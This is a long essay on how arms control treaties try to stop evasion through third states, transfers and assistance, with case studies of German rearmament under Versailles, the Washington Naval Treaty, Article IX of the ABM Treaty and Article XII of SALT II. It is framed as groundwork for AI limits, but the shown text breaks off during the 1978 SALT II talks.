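# Clauses against evasion in arms control treaties, and how to write them for AI

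## How treaty limits are evaded and the clauses written to stop it

Arms control treaties limit how many weapons each state may own, how large they may be or where they may be placed, or ban them entirely. A state can comply with such a limit on paper and still evade it by working through an ally, a foreign factory or a private company that the treaty does not bind. Drafters have tried to prevent this for about a century, with clauses ranging from a short ban on selling the weapon to a broad promise not to help anyone acquire it. The international limits now proposed for artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same problem, and it may be harder to solve because much of what they would cover is software, which is easier to transfer than a warship.

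### Why outsiders stay free

The problem starts with Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty creates no "obligations or rights for a third State" without that state's consent (United Nations Treaty Series, 1980). Under Article 35, an outside state takes on a duty only if the parties intend this and the state expressly accepts the duty in writing. A later convention, on treaties made by international organisations, has an article almost identical to Article 34. The scholarly commentary *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025) treats it as a fundamental principle that treaties rest on consent and operate only between those who gave it. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the text, hardly debated this principle and spent its time on the consequences and exceptions.

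Two states that limit their own arsenals cannot forbid a non-party (a state that has not joined the treaty) from building weapons. They can only make promises about their own dealings with non-parties, and every clause against evasion is such a promise.

### Twenty extra launchers

Suppose states A and B agree that each may hold 100 missile launchers, and write down nothing else. A wants 20 more. C is A's ally and has not joined the treaty.

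The simplest way for A to evade a limit of 100 launchers is to build 120 and give 20 to C. A's own count stays at 100, C has broken no promise, and B faces 120 launchers instead of the 100 it bargained for. A non-transfer clause, a promise not to give limited or banned items to others, prohibits this. The parties can still disagree about what counts as giving. If A's own crews keep operating the 20 launchers in C, A may claim that it has transferred nothing. But then A still holds 120 launchers and has broken the limit.

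A might also keep the 20 and station them on C's soil. This would evade a ceiling on launchers "on A's territory" but not a ceiling on launchers that A "holds", which includes those abroad. Even under the stricter ceiling, A could move part of its lawful 100 to a site abroad much nearer to B, which could trouble B more than 20 extra launchers far away. A ban on deployment abroad would prevent both.

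Now suppose that no launcher crosses a border. A sends C engineers, lends it money and opens a test range, and C builds the 20 itself. A non-transfer clause does not cover this, because A has handed over nothing that the treaty limits. The clause meant to cover it is an assistance ban, a promise not to help, encourage or induce others to do what the treaty forbids. But the treaty only forbids A and B to go above 100, so C, with 20, is doing nothing that it would forbid even to a party. The usual form of assistance ban therefore fits a total prohibition much better than a numerical ceiling. Under a ceiling, the drafters have to state that helping a non-party to get any launcher at all counts as banned assistance.

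Sending parts or blueprints falls somewhere between transferring finished weapons and helping another country build them. A could ship 20 unassembled launchers to C for C to put together. A non-transfer clause covers that shipment only if it covers components, meaning parts that the treaty itself limits, and a treaty can't sensibly limit ordinary steel and truck axles. Sending blueprints is an intangible transfer, which passes on designs, data, software or skill without shipping a physical object. Unless the non-transfer clause mentions such transfers, B has to rely on a ban on assistance, if the treaty has one.

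A company from A, or its subsidiary in a fourth country, may also sell C the launchers, which lets A's government call the sale private commerce. Drafters can address this by making each party responsible for its companies. They can also add a non-circumvention clause, a general promise not to defeat the treaty's limits by indirect routes. This is the broadest clause, covering company sales as well as routes the drafters did not foresee, but it leaves A and B to disagree over what "defeat" means.

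In another clause, A promises not to take on obligations to other states that conflict with the treaty. A might otherwise sign a defence pact that commits it to supply C with launchers, after promising B not to supply them. The treaty with B cannot cancel C's rights under the pact, because C never consented to that treaty. Where a treaty has none of these clauses, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention still requires A to perform it in good faith. This gives B a ground for protest against a scheme that makes the limit meaningless, but no agreed test of what counts as such a scheme.

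### Germany and the Treaty of Versailles

Germany used most of these routes in the 1920s, but to keep up its own skills on foreign soil rather than to arm an ally. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned the country from producing aircraft, armoured vehicles, submarines and chemical weapons. Inspectors from an Inter-Allied Control Commission were to oversee the dismantling of the arms industry and the destruction of stockpiles, according to the historian Ian Ona Johnson's *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*.

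Article 191 of the Treaty of Versailles, as reprinted by the Mazal Library, banned building or acquiring any submarine, even a commercial one, "in Germany". This wording left room for German firms to work on submarines abroad. In 1922 German shipyards set up a design bureau in the Netherlands, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS). According to *The Inter-War Years*, a history of the U-boat arm, three German yards provided the capital, the head office was in The Hague, and the German naval ministry also contributed money from 1925. The arms maker Krupp owned one of the yards, and American prosecutors described the bureau at the post-war trial of Krupp managers. Their opening statement, in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 10* (1947), cites a secret navy history on the bureau's purpose, which was "to keep together an efficient German submarine office" and keep it in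 practice by working for foreign navies. The bureau sold two submarines to Turkey before 1927, and yards in Spain and Finland built others to its designs.

A witness and the prosecutors at Nuremberg disagreed about whether the submarine bureau in The Hague broke the Versailles Treaty or only evaded it. In an interrogation that the history site PHDN reproduces, the witness maintained that the navy had always meant to fulfil "the word of the Versailles Treaty". Germans had developed the submarines, he said, "not in Germany and not in the Navy, but in Holland". The prosecutors called the bureau an obvious breach, citing among others Article 168, which ordered Germany to close every unapproved establishment for making or designing arms. Their reading seems the better one, since German yards owned the bureau and the German Admiralty had approved it. But it did little to help the Allies at the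 time, because they could send inspectors to the Krupp works in Essen but not to The Hague. The Netherlands had stayed neutral in the war and had no obligations to them under the treaty.

Krupp similarly moved gun work to Sweden, another neutral country. It licensed the Swedish firm Bofors to copy some of its artillery designs and shared its knowledge of making gun steel. In return, Bofors opened its works to Krupp's staff and took over contracts for guns for the Netherlands and Denmark that Versailles prevented Krupp from fulfilling in Germany. Krupp also brought German officers to Sweden to watch firing tests. A Swedish law against foreign capital in Swedish arms firms ended the arrangement in 1935.

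A state can also evade a treaty through another party to it. In 1920 Krupp's shipyard sold submarine blueprints to Japan, one of the five powers that had negotiated Versailles, and German constructors supervised the building at the Kawasaki yard. The treaty's submarine ban applied to Germany but not to its customers.

The largest scheme was in the Soviet Union, whose government had taken no part in the peace conference and did not want to uphold its results. Johnson (2021), in *Partners in Arms*, counts four jointly run military sites there: an airfield at Lipetsk, a tank school and testing ground near Kazan, and two chemical weapons grounds, one near Moscow and a larger one near Samara that replaced it. All but one of Germany's aircraft makers sent prototypes to Lipetsk. Fewer than a thousand Germans took part in the training, but the German officer corps numbered only 4,000, and more than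 40 men who later became generals visited, studied or taught in the Soviet Union.

The German army's commander, Hans von Seeckt, first hoped that German-run factories on Soviet soil would supply his army with munitions. Most of the factories failed because the early Soviet state was so poor, as Johnson relates in an earlier article for War on the Rocks, *Sowing the Wind*. The testing grounds and schools did far more for German rearmament, since the engineers who worked at Kazan came home with designs that led to the tanks Germany used in the Second World War. Germany gained mostly knowledge and practice, which a clause against shipping finished weapons would not have covered.

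The size of that gain is somewhat uncertain. Johnson told the University of Notre Dame, in *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance*, that Germany could not have started a war without the secret work. The German accounts come from authors who had reasons to exaggerate, and Krupp sent one of these accounts to the High Command in 1940 to justify higher prices. The dates of Germany's rearmament are harder to exaggerate. Germany declared itself free of the treaty's military limits on 16 March 1935. According to the navy's own history, its first new submarine entered service on 29 June, and twelve were in service by 1 October.

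The Allies also lacked the will to enforce the treaty. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* exposed the munitions traffic with Russia, which brought down the German government, but the joint bases then grew. In January 1927 the Control Commission reported that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming", and the Allies still did not act. Johnson blames indifference in Washington, sympathy for Germany in London and a France too weak to move alone. A tighter Article 191 would have removed an excuse for inaction, but not these causes of it.

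### The Washington Naval Treaty

While Germany was setting up its Dutch bureau, the leading naval powers were writing clauses against other kinds of evasion. The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It capped the replacement tonnage of each fleet's capital ships, the largest warships, at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Several parties had shipyards that could build for foreign customers, and the three largest fleets had surplus ships to dispose of.

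The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (British Treaty Series, 1924) addresses evasion first in its size limits. Under Article V, no capital ship above 35,000 tons may be "acquired by, or constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" any party. This wording covers a battleship that Britain buys, one that it builds, one that a foreign yard builds to its order, and one that a British yard builds for someone else. Articles IX and XI repeat the wording for aircraft carriers and smaller warships.

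Four further articles concern other navies:

- Article XV holds any warship that a party's yards build for a non-party to the same limits on size and guns as the parties' own ships of that type.
- Article XVI obliges the party to tell the others promptly when its yard signs such a contract and when it lays the keel, and to give the ship's dimensions.
- Article XVII bars a party at war from using as its own a warship that its yards are building for another power, or have built and not yet delivered. Without it, a party could have kept a reserve fleet on its slipways under foreign names.
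- Article XVIII forbids a party to dispose of a warship "by gift, sale or any mode of transfer" in such a way that it may join any foreign navy.

Article XVIII bans every transfer of a party's existing warships, whether to other parties or to outsiders. Article XV limits the size and armament of warships built for outsiders, but not their number. In the launcher example, A could not transfer any of its own launchers to C, but it could build C as many new ones as C would pay for, provided that none exceeded the limits on A's own. The compromise kept the shipyards in business and stopped outsiders from having a party's yards build them a ship bigger than any the parties allowed themselves.

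None of the four articles covers drawings, engineers or a shipyard run by a party's company in a non-party's port, though German shipbuilders were then doing something close to this with submarines. *Section II.—Naval clauses* (Office of the Historian) records that Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving the treaty, with effect from 31 December 1936. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 nevertheless kept the transfer ban in nearly the same words, as Article 22, and named submarines in it.

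### Four views on the wording

Later drafters have held four lasting positions on how much such clauses should cover. Some would list the forbidden transfers, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in Article IX of their 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences, so that each party knows exactly what it has given up. Others would ban circumvention in general, as the same two governments did in Article XII of SALT II, their 1979 agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, because no list can foresee every route. Governments that routinely arm their allies accept a ban on transfers only if it exempts existing alliance arrangements. The strictest drafters would forbid all help to anyone, including allies and states outside the treaty, because they think nobody should have the weapon or help to make it.

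## Article IX of the ABM Treaty and the case for naming forbidden transfers

The best-known short list of forbidden transfers is Article IX of the ABM Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The treaty restricted weapons built to shoot down long-range missiles in flight. Each government feared that it would have to build more missiles if the other could defend its whole territory. Article III therefore allowed each side only two defended areas, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles in each, and a 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. With limits this low, extra launchers held by an ally or placed on its soil would have undermined the treaty.

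### The case for a list

A promise restrains a government only if its officials can tell what they have promised. In 1972 the United States had allies within reach of shorter-range Soviet missiles and wanted to keep the option of defending them, so its negotiators insisted that the treaty not restrict such defences. Under a general promise not to circumvent the treaty, Moscow could have protested against every air-defence battery that Washington sold to West Germany by claiming it was part of a larger missile shield. Article IX prohibited such a sale only if the battery was an ABM system or a component of one, so that was all American lawyers had to determine.

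A vague promise may also restrain one side more than the other, because a government with cautious lawyers and a watchful legislature will tend to read it broadly, while a less scrupulous government reads it as narrowly as it likes.

A specific ban is also easier to enforce. The parties checked compliance with satellites and other intelligence equipment, and a satellite can photograph a radar but can't show why it was built. Article VI required each side to place any new radar for early warning of missile attack on the edge of its territory, facing outward. In 1983 the United States announced that it had found a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. An analyst cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *Updating radars violates treaty* pointed out that the inland site alone made it a violation. The United States didn't have to prove what the radar was for,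 and in 1989 the Soviet government offered to dismantle it without conditions.

The ABM Treaty was an easy case for a list, though, because the United States had little missile defence technology to share with its allies. It did supply Britain with missiles for its nuclear submarines, and it left itself free to transfer offensive weapons. On 18 April 1972 its delegation stated that Article IX set no precedent for a treaty on offensive weapons, whose transfer was "a far more complex issue". The statement appears in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the record of interpretations that accompanied the treaty.

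### The words of Article IX

Article IX of the 1972 ABM Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is a single sentence in which each party promises "not to transfer to other States, and not to deploy outside its national territory" any ABM systems or components "limited by this Treaty".

The treaty does not define "transfer", which ordinarily covers gifts, sales and loans. "Other States" includes the other parties as well as outsiders, so when negotiators prepared in 1997 to let four successors of the Soviet Union join, they had to write an exemption allowing the four to pass equipment among themselves. But "other States" does not mention companies, so a government could argue that it had transferred an item to a private firm abroad and not to a state.

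The ban on deployment "outside its national territory" covers weapons that a party keeps under its own control, such as A's launchers on C's soil in the earlier example. It does not clearly prohibit testing abroad. The United States named Kwajalein Atoll, in a Pacific territory that it administered but had not annexed, as one of its two ABM test ranges. The Soviet delegation replied that the two sides already had a common understanding on test ranges.

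The meaning of "components" comes from Article II, which defines an ABM system by its function, "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory", and lists what such a system "currently" consists of: interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Each of these counts as an ABM component if a party has constructed and deployed it for an ABM role, or if it is "of a type tested in an ABM mode". Article II also covers components under construction, in testing, under repair or in storage, so a party could not escape the ban by shipping a half-built or retired launcher.

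Whether a radar had been tested "in an ABM mode" could decide whether exporting it was lawful. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence observed the radar of a Soviet air-defence missile, the SA-5, operating at an ABM test range during ABM tests. If this was testing "in an ABM mode", every radar of that type became an ABM radar and Article IX prohibited its export. In 1978 the two governments agreed on a still-secret definition under which tracking a missile did not by itself count as such testing. The Soviet Union later sold the SA-5 to Libya.

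The phrase "limited by this Treaty" raises the question of whether Article IX covers weapons that did not exist in 1972, such as lasers. The State Department (1972), in its 10 June letter to Nixon on the treaty, took the functional definition to cover them. On that reading, neither side could deploy a new device that could replace an interceptor, launcher or radar unless the two first agreed on limits for it. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a broader reading, which exempted new technologies from the limits on development and testing. If "ABM system" meant only the hardware of 1972, a party could also have given an ally a laser without breaking Article IX.

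Two other provisions support Article IX. Agreed Statement G, which the heads of both delegations initialled on the day of signature, extends Article IX to "technical descriptions or blueprints specially worked out for the construction of" ABM systems and components. Article X bars the parties from taking on international obligations that would conflict with the treaty, and the State Department assured Nixon that the treaty did not conflict with any existing US obligations.

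### What the list leaves out

Statement G covers only documents "specially worked out" for an ABM system. It does not cover a general manual on radar design or the drawings of a rocket motor used in several kinds of missile. It also does not mention training, advice or visiting engineers. Other treaties go further in restricting the sharing of designs.

The list also covers only whole interceptors, launchers and radars. A guidance computer, a mirror or a heat sensor counts as a component only if it can substitute for one of the three. In its letter, the State Department accepted that a party could use such devices as "adjuncts" to a permitted ABM system.

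Article IX does not cover defences against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. Article VI bars the parties from giving them the ability to counter strategic missiles, but it has no agreed measure of that ability. The Bush administration conceded in 1990 that almost any air-defence missile has some of that ability, and that the treaty was meant to forbid only a militarily significant amount.

Early-warning radars are also outside Article IX. According to the State Department's letter, an "ABM radar" is one built for target tracking or missile control, "but not early warning". Article VI requires a party to put new early-warning radars on the edge of its own territory, so it can't deploy them in other countries. But no article stops a party from selling one to an ally that would run it itself.

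### The radars at Thule and Fylingdales

In 1972 the United States already had early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and at Fylingdales Moor in England. Article VI restricted only radars deployed "in the future", so these could stay. In July 1983 the US Air Force ordered a phased-array radar for Thule, which steers its beam electronically and can follow many targets at once. It began operating in 1987, and construction of a similar radar started at Fylingdales in 1989.

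The Soviet Foreign Ministry protested on 24 July 1987, as the Los Angeles Times article *Radar Warning System at Edge of World Angers Soviets, Eskimos* reported. It argued that the treaty prohibited such a qualitatively new system outside American territory, and that Thule could become part of a missile shield. Agreed Statement F supported the complaint, because it bans large phased-array radars except for listed purposes, and the exception for early warning is subject to Article VI's rule about location. The United States replied that the treaty permits modernising existing radars.

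*U.S.-Soviet Radar Race Could Stall Arms Control*, in the Los Angeles Times, found a flaw in that reply. Article VII gives the right to modernise "ABM systems or their components", and early-warning radars are not components, so the definition that kept Thule and Fylingdales out of Article IX also kept them out of Article VII. American officials had also compared Thule to a grandfather's axe, which is still the same axe after two new handles and a new head. The article answered that the Air Force had built a different and illegal kind of radar, as if it had turned the axe into a chainsaw.

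The treaty's purpose gave the American side a better argument. Accurate warning makes both sides safer, and radars so far from the United States could add little to its defence. But the treaty's words favour the Soviet reading, since a new phased-array radar on an old site is still a radar deployed after 1972. The US Air Force had told Congress in April 1980 that it would not build phased arrays at the two sites, partly because of possible conflict with the treaty. The American negotiators of 1972 disagreed about the radars. Their chief, Gerard Smith, thought both were probably violations, while another delegate, Sidney Graybeal, defended them. When asked in 1987 to rate the radars on a scale where 100 meant the clearest violation, John Rhinelander, the delegation's legal adviser, put Thule at about 60 and Fylingdales at about 70.

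In 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop building its radar at Krasnoyarsk if the United States halted work on its radar at Thule and gave up the one at Fylingdales. The United States refused. The dispute also spread to Denmark, and *The Modernization of the US Radar Installation at Thule, Greenland* (Fischer 1993) recounts how the Thule radar became a major issue in security policy there in early 1987. At the treaty's third five-year review, in 1988, the United States wanted to concentrate on Soviet violations. In instructions printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, it told its delegation to avoid an "article by article" discussion and any debate on "the precise legal meanings" of the provisions. In February 1990 the United States agreed to let Soviet experts visit Thule and Fylingdales, but it kept the radars.

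### Allied research and the Arrow interceptor

In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to develop a nationwide missile defence, which raised the possibility of a different kind of evasion. The treaty barred the United States from building such a defence, but its allies could do some of the research. This mattered little in practice, because European companies had won less than one per cent of SDI contracts by 1990.

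Article IX forbade a party to transfer items to others but not to receive them. A German laboratory could design a sensor and send it to the United States without breaking the treaty, because Germany was not a party and the Americans had transferred nothing. But an American contractor first had to tell the laboratory what to make, and that specification could itself be a forbidden transfer. Statement G allowed a specification for a mirror, because a mirror by itself is not a component, but not one for a complete interceptor. For some assemblies, it was unclear whether they could substitute for a component, and the Defense Department judged whether its own programmes complied.

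The Soviet government complained more broadly that the whole of SDI was contrary to the treaty's purpose. American supporters of missile defence found the wording too strict. *Removing the ABM Treaty Obstacle to U.S. and Soviet Defenses Against Missiles*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, called for an agreement to ease the ban on transferring non-nuclear ABM technology to allies, and named Britain, Germany and Israel. Supporters of this change presumably thought the gaps in Statement G were too narrow for the cooperation they wanted. Neither side got what it wanted, and Article IX stayed as it was.

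A different definition determined what help the United States could lawfully give with the Arrow, an Israeli interceptor that SDI helped to pay for. Its designers reportedly meant it to stop missiles with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometres. If it could defend only against shorter-range missiles, the United States could lawfully send Israel parts, blueprints or finished interceptors. If it could also counter strategic missiles, Article VI forbade the United States from helping to give it that ability, and Article IX might forbid the transfers as well.

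The treaty did not define a strategic missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains what the negotiators understood by the term in 1972. For land-based missiles, it meant a range of 5,500 kilometres. Submarine-launched missiles counted at much shorter ranges, and the limits covered a Soviet one with a range of only 1,400 kilometres. Arrow's targets had ranges below both figures, but not far below the second. The Soviet Union voiced concern about the new American-backed interceptors as a group, just as Washington did about Soviet ones. There was no agreed figure to settle either complaint, and work on Arrow continued.

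### The agreements of 1997

On 26 September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed a set of agreements to repair the treaty's definitions. The texts appear in Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents*. Two of them concerned defences against shorter-range missiles, which the United States wanted to develop after Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991. Under the first, an interceptor did not count as an ABM weapon if tests kept within three limits:

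- The interceptor flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second.
- The target missile flew no faster than 5 kilometres per second.
- The target's range was no more than 3,500 kilometres.

A party could then sell such an interceptor to an ally without breaking Article IX, since Article II does not cover a weapon that was neither built for an ABM role nor tested "in an ABM mode". The new limit on target range was generous, at two and a half times the range of the shortest-range submarine missile that the 1972 negotiators had treated as strategic.

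The second agreement dealt with faster interceptors. It kept the same limits on targets and banned basing the interceptors in space, but, as the Congressional Research Service notes, each country still had to decide for itself whether a fast system complied. Even supporters of exact limits had found no speed that separated a harmless interceptor from a dangerous one, and the negotiators relied on general principles instead. The parties declared that these defences "must not lead to violation or circumvention of the Treaty", that they would not deploy them against each other, and that the number deployed would match the missile threat each party faced.

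The other problem was that the Soviet Union left equipment outside Russia when it broke up. Its range for testing ABM interceptors was in Kazakhstan. It had two early-warning radars in Ukraine and one each in Kazakhstan, Latvia and Azerbaijan, and Russia had begun another in Belarus. The Congressional Research Service argued that if Russia alone had inherited the treaty, all these sites would have been inconsistent with it. Under the State Department's 1972 reading, Article IX applied only to the test range, while the new radar in Belarus would have broken Article VI.

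A memorandum on succession, signed the same day, solved this by redefining "national territory" as the combined territories of Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Its Article VII exempted transfers among the four from both Article IX and Statement G, though together they could still have only one defended area. The memorandum's Article V let them keep using existing sites in Latvia and Azerbaijan, which were not parties, if the host consented. Its Article III bound each successor in all its activities, wherever it carried them out and whether "independently or in cooperation with any other State". This was broader than Article IX of the treaty, because it covered joint work in a country outside the treaty even if nobody transferred anything.

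The dispute then moved to Washington, where the Clinton administration maintained that the memorandum only carried out the existing treaty and did not need the Senate's consent. Many in Congress replied that it changed the parties and the territory, and so amended the treaty. Some of them opposed it mainly because it would prolong a treaty they wanted to end. The Senate made submission of the memorandum a condition of an unrelated treaty on conventional forces, and the president agreed. In late April 2000 he had still not submitted the memorandum, which could not take effect until every signatory had ratified or approved it.

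### Transfers, definitions and the end of the treaty

Article IX seems to have prevented the evasion it named. The main American charges of the 1980s concerned Krasnoyarsk, radar parts at Gomel, reloadable launchers and air-defence radars at test ranges, and none was that Moscow had given an ABM system to another state. It is hard to know how much credit the wording deserves, because the United States had little reason to place ABM systems with an ally after it dismantled its only site in the 1970s, having judged the protection not worth the cost.

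The arguments moved to the definitions, as opponents of lists would have predicted, but a clear definition could also help settle a dispute. Krasnoyarsk ended in a Soviet retreat because anyone could measure how far the radar stood from the border. Thule and Fylingdales stayed in dispute because nobody had defined whether new equipment at an old site counted as deployment "in the future". According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says US Radar Violates ABM Treaty*, Russia also objected in 2000 to a 40-metre American-backed radar station at Vardø in Norway. American and Norwegian officials replied that it tracked debris in orbit, a purpose that Agreed Statement F expressly permits. Theodore Postol, a missile-defence specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed with the Russians that the station broke "the spirit" of the treaty. A general clause might have given that complaint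 a legal basis, though Russia would still have had to prove what the radar was for.

In 1995 some American legislators tried to change the treaty's definitions without Moscow, by putting an American definition of the systems it covered into a Senate defence bill. Senator John Glenn's *Analysis of 1995 Missile Defense Proposals in the Senate* objected that this circumvented the treaty's amendment procedure, and four senators offered a bipartisan substitute. The Clinton administration preferred a smaller national missile defence that it described as compatible with the treaty. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-199*, Defence Secretary William Perry told the Senate that nothing the government was doing or planning would violate the treaty.

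That position became harder to hold as the plans took shape. They included upgrades to the radars at Thule and Fylingdales, and the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense and Early Warning Radars* warned that Congress might question whether the upgrades were legal. For years Washington had kept the two radars outside Article IX by classing them as early-warning radars. Once they tracked targets for American interceptors, they would fit the State Department's description of an ABM radar, which Article IX forbade the United States to deploy in Greenland or England. No plausible reading of the article allowed the plan, so the United States had to amend the treaty or leave it. The Federation of American Scientists' collection *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Texts* includes a draft protocol from January 2000, when the United States was trying to renegotiate the treaty. The two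 sides never agreed on an amendment, and the United States withdrew in 2002.

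## Article XII of SALT II and the case for an open-ended ban

Drafters who distrust lists like Article IX of the ABM Treaty prefer a clause like Article XII of SALT II, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979. In Article XII, each government promised that it would not circumvent the treaty's provisions, whether by way of another state or "in any other manner" (*United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, reprinted by the American Presidency Project).

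This promise mainly protected numerical limits. Each side could have up to 2,400 strategic weapons at first and 2,250 by the end of 1981. The total counted launchers for intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, heavy bombers, and some ballistic missiles carried by aircraft. Lower ceilings applied to missiles with several independently aimed warheads. In Article XIII, both sides also promised, as they had in the ABM Treaty, not to take on international obligations that would conflict with SALT II.

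### Weapons that arrive after the list

A list of banned evasions can include only those its drafters have thought of, and the SALT II negotiators ran into this problem before they had finished the treaty. In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on its outline at Vladivostok, including a 600-kilometre limit on the range of missiles launched from bombers. The Soviet side took this to cover all such missiles. The Americans replied that they had meant only ballistic missiles, which coast to their targets along an arc, and not cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft.

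*The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980) describes how the cruise missile repeatedly halted the talks over the next four years. Carter said in 1977 that at the time of Vladivostok "the cruise missile capability was not well-understood". The new American missile was about six metres long and narrow enough to fit a torpedo tube. Nearly the same missile could be launched from a bomber, a submarine or a truck, so a limit on one kind of launcher left the Americans free to use another.

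Negotiators can respond by adding more names, but the text soon becomes very long. NTI's *SALT II* (1979) lists eight agreed interpretations for the definition of a heavy bomber alone, one of which required the Soviet Union to alter 31 tanker aircraft so that they visibly could not serve as bombers. The treaty even banned missile launchers on lake beds, yet it left out the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile aimed at Europe. The Backfire bomber, which the Americans thought could reach the United States, was covered only by an unsigned Soviet letter.

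Naming some routes can also suggest that the others are lawful. If a treaty bans the transfer of missiles and blueprints, a government lawyer can argue that the drafters considered the subject and chose to allow training courses. A general clause removes that argument. It also covers schemes whose individual steps are harmless. In the launcher example, B could complain about a loan to C, a private sale of heavy trucks and jobs in C for retired missile engineers as a single scheme, even if no single step broke the treaty.

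Article XII gave each side specific words to cite, in addition to the duty governments already have to carry out their treaties in good faith. Good faith is a general principle, and a government accused of breaching it can easily treat the accusation as an insult. The two governments could cite Article XII in the Standing Consultative Commission, where Article XVII allowed them to discuss compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous".

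### Two Soviet drafts of 1975

The Soviet Union proposed both a general clause and a specific one years before SALT II was signed. Both proposals appear in the joint draft of 13 November 1975, in which the negotiators put disputed wording in brackets and marked whose it was. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* contains the draft and a top-secret American paper on how to change it.

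The Soviet Article XIV, the specific clause, would have barred each party from transferring strategic offensive arms to other states or assisting in their development, in particular by passing on components, technical descriptions or blueprints. The word "assist" would have covered training and advice, which the ABM Treaty's Agreed Statement G did not mention. The article would presumably also have ended the American supply of missiles for British submarines.

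The general clause, the Soviet Article XIII, barred each party from actions that could lead to the weakening or circumvention of the agreement's provisions, through third states or in any other manner. The clause signed in 1979 kept the open-ended reference to "any other manner" but dropped the words about weakening and about actions that could lead to it. Moscow could have objected under the 1975 wording to an American arms sale that might one day make the limits matter less, but under the 1979 wording it would have had to show that the sale circumvented a limit.

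A footnote in the draft records what the Soviet side hoped to gain from the general clause. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, proposed that the United States promise, in a statement connected with Article XIII, not to build up nuclear systems located within reach of Soviet territory and to take steps to reduce them. These "forward-based systems" were mainly American aircraft stationed in Europe and Asia. In September 1975 the American delegate, U. Alexis Johnson, refused even to put them on the agenda for the next round of talks.

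Semenov's request supports the main worry of those who prefer lists. A general ban on circumvention had been proposed only a few months earlier, and the Soviet side was already using it to reopen a dispute about alliance forces that it had failed to win directly. But the request also suggests that Soviet officials did not trust the general wording to cover those forces without an American statement that it did.

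The American paper proposed deleting both Soviet articles and postponing the subject. Washington wanted to record what the two sides had already agreed and leave the rest for later talks. The paper did not change the article on conflicting obligations, which had no brackets and became Article XIII of the signed treaty almost word for word. That article constrained the United States little, since it covers only obligations that a party takes on after the treaty, not older alliance commitments.

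### Why the allies worried about cruise missiles

By 1977 the transfer question centred on Western Europe. The Soviet Union was replacing its old missiles aimed at the region with the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of over 4,800 kilometres. Huisken puts the number of launchers at about 140 by the end of 1979. NATO had withdrawn its land-based missiles of comparable range from 1963 onwards, without replacing them. The American cruise missile looked like a replacement. In tests it had flown more than 3,200 kilometres, and its designers expected it to land within about 100 metres of its target.

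SALT II threatened the allies' access to the cruise missile in two ways. First, a protocol banned the deployment of ground- and sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges over 600 kilometres, though it allowed tests and was to last only until the end of 1981. Second, there was the transfer ban. In talks with Vance and Carter in September 1977, the Soviet side insisted on precise treaty language against passing strategic weapon technology to third parties, which Huisken thinks was plainly directed at cruise missiles for NATO. Even a temporary protocol could have done lasting harm if the allies also could not buy the missile or learn how to build it.

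The fears became public in December 1977, when NATO ministers met. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told them that Washington had not promised to withhold cruise missile technology from its allies while the protocol was in force, and that the proposed treaty would leave the alliance free to deploy long-range cruise missiles in Europe later. The next day, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance said that the protocol's limits would end completely when it expired.

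Brown's assurance was accurate but could not settle much, because the two sides were still negotiating the clause and he could not know what Moscow would later claim Washington had promised. The Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* (1979) describes how the allies' worries returned during 1978. The German politician Kurt Birrenbach called the option of acquiring the missiles after three years "a highly doubtful prospect". The allies expected Moscow to demand an extension of the protocol in return for the next treaty, and Huisken records that Soviet officials were open about wanting one.

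The Heritage Foundation had reason to dwell on European doubts, because it was trying to explain to American opponents of SALT II why European leaders would not join them. Its paper also records that the leaders of Britain, France and West Germany publicly backed the treaty at a summit in Guadeloupe in January 1979. They seem to have been worried about the clause, but not enough to oppose the treaty. *Beyond Parity*, a history of Europe's part in the talks during the Carter years, argues that the allies also began to shape American arms control policy, which led to separate negotiations on intermediate-range missiles.

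### The trade of April 1978

When Vance travelled to Moscow in April 1978, the transfer of cruise missile technology was among the main unresolved issues. According to Huisken, the chief result of the three-day visit was a tentative Soviet offer to replace the specific ban on transfers with a general non-circumvention clause, which would limit what NATO could obtain without naming specific items.

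Vance's own report, *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, supports this account. After a private meeting on 20 April with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, Vance wrote that Gromyko had accepted the American "fall back language" but had argued that the two sides also had to agree on what it meant. Vance replied only that the language "speaks for itself" and that the United States would not circumvent the agreement.

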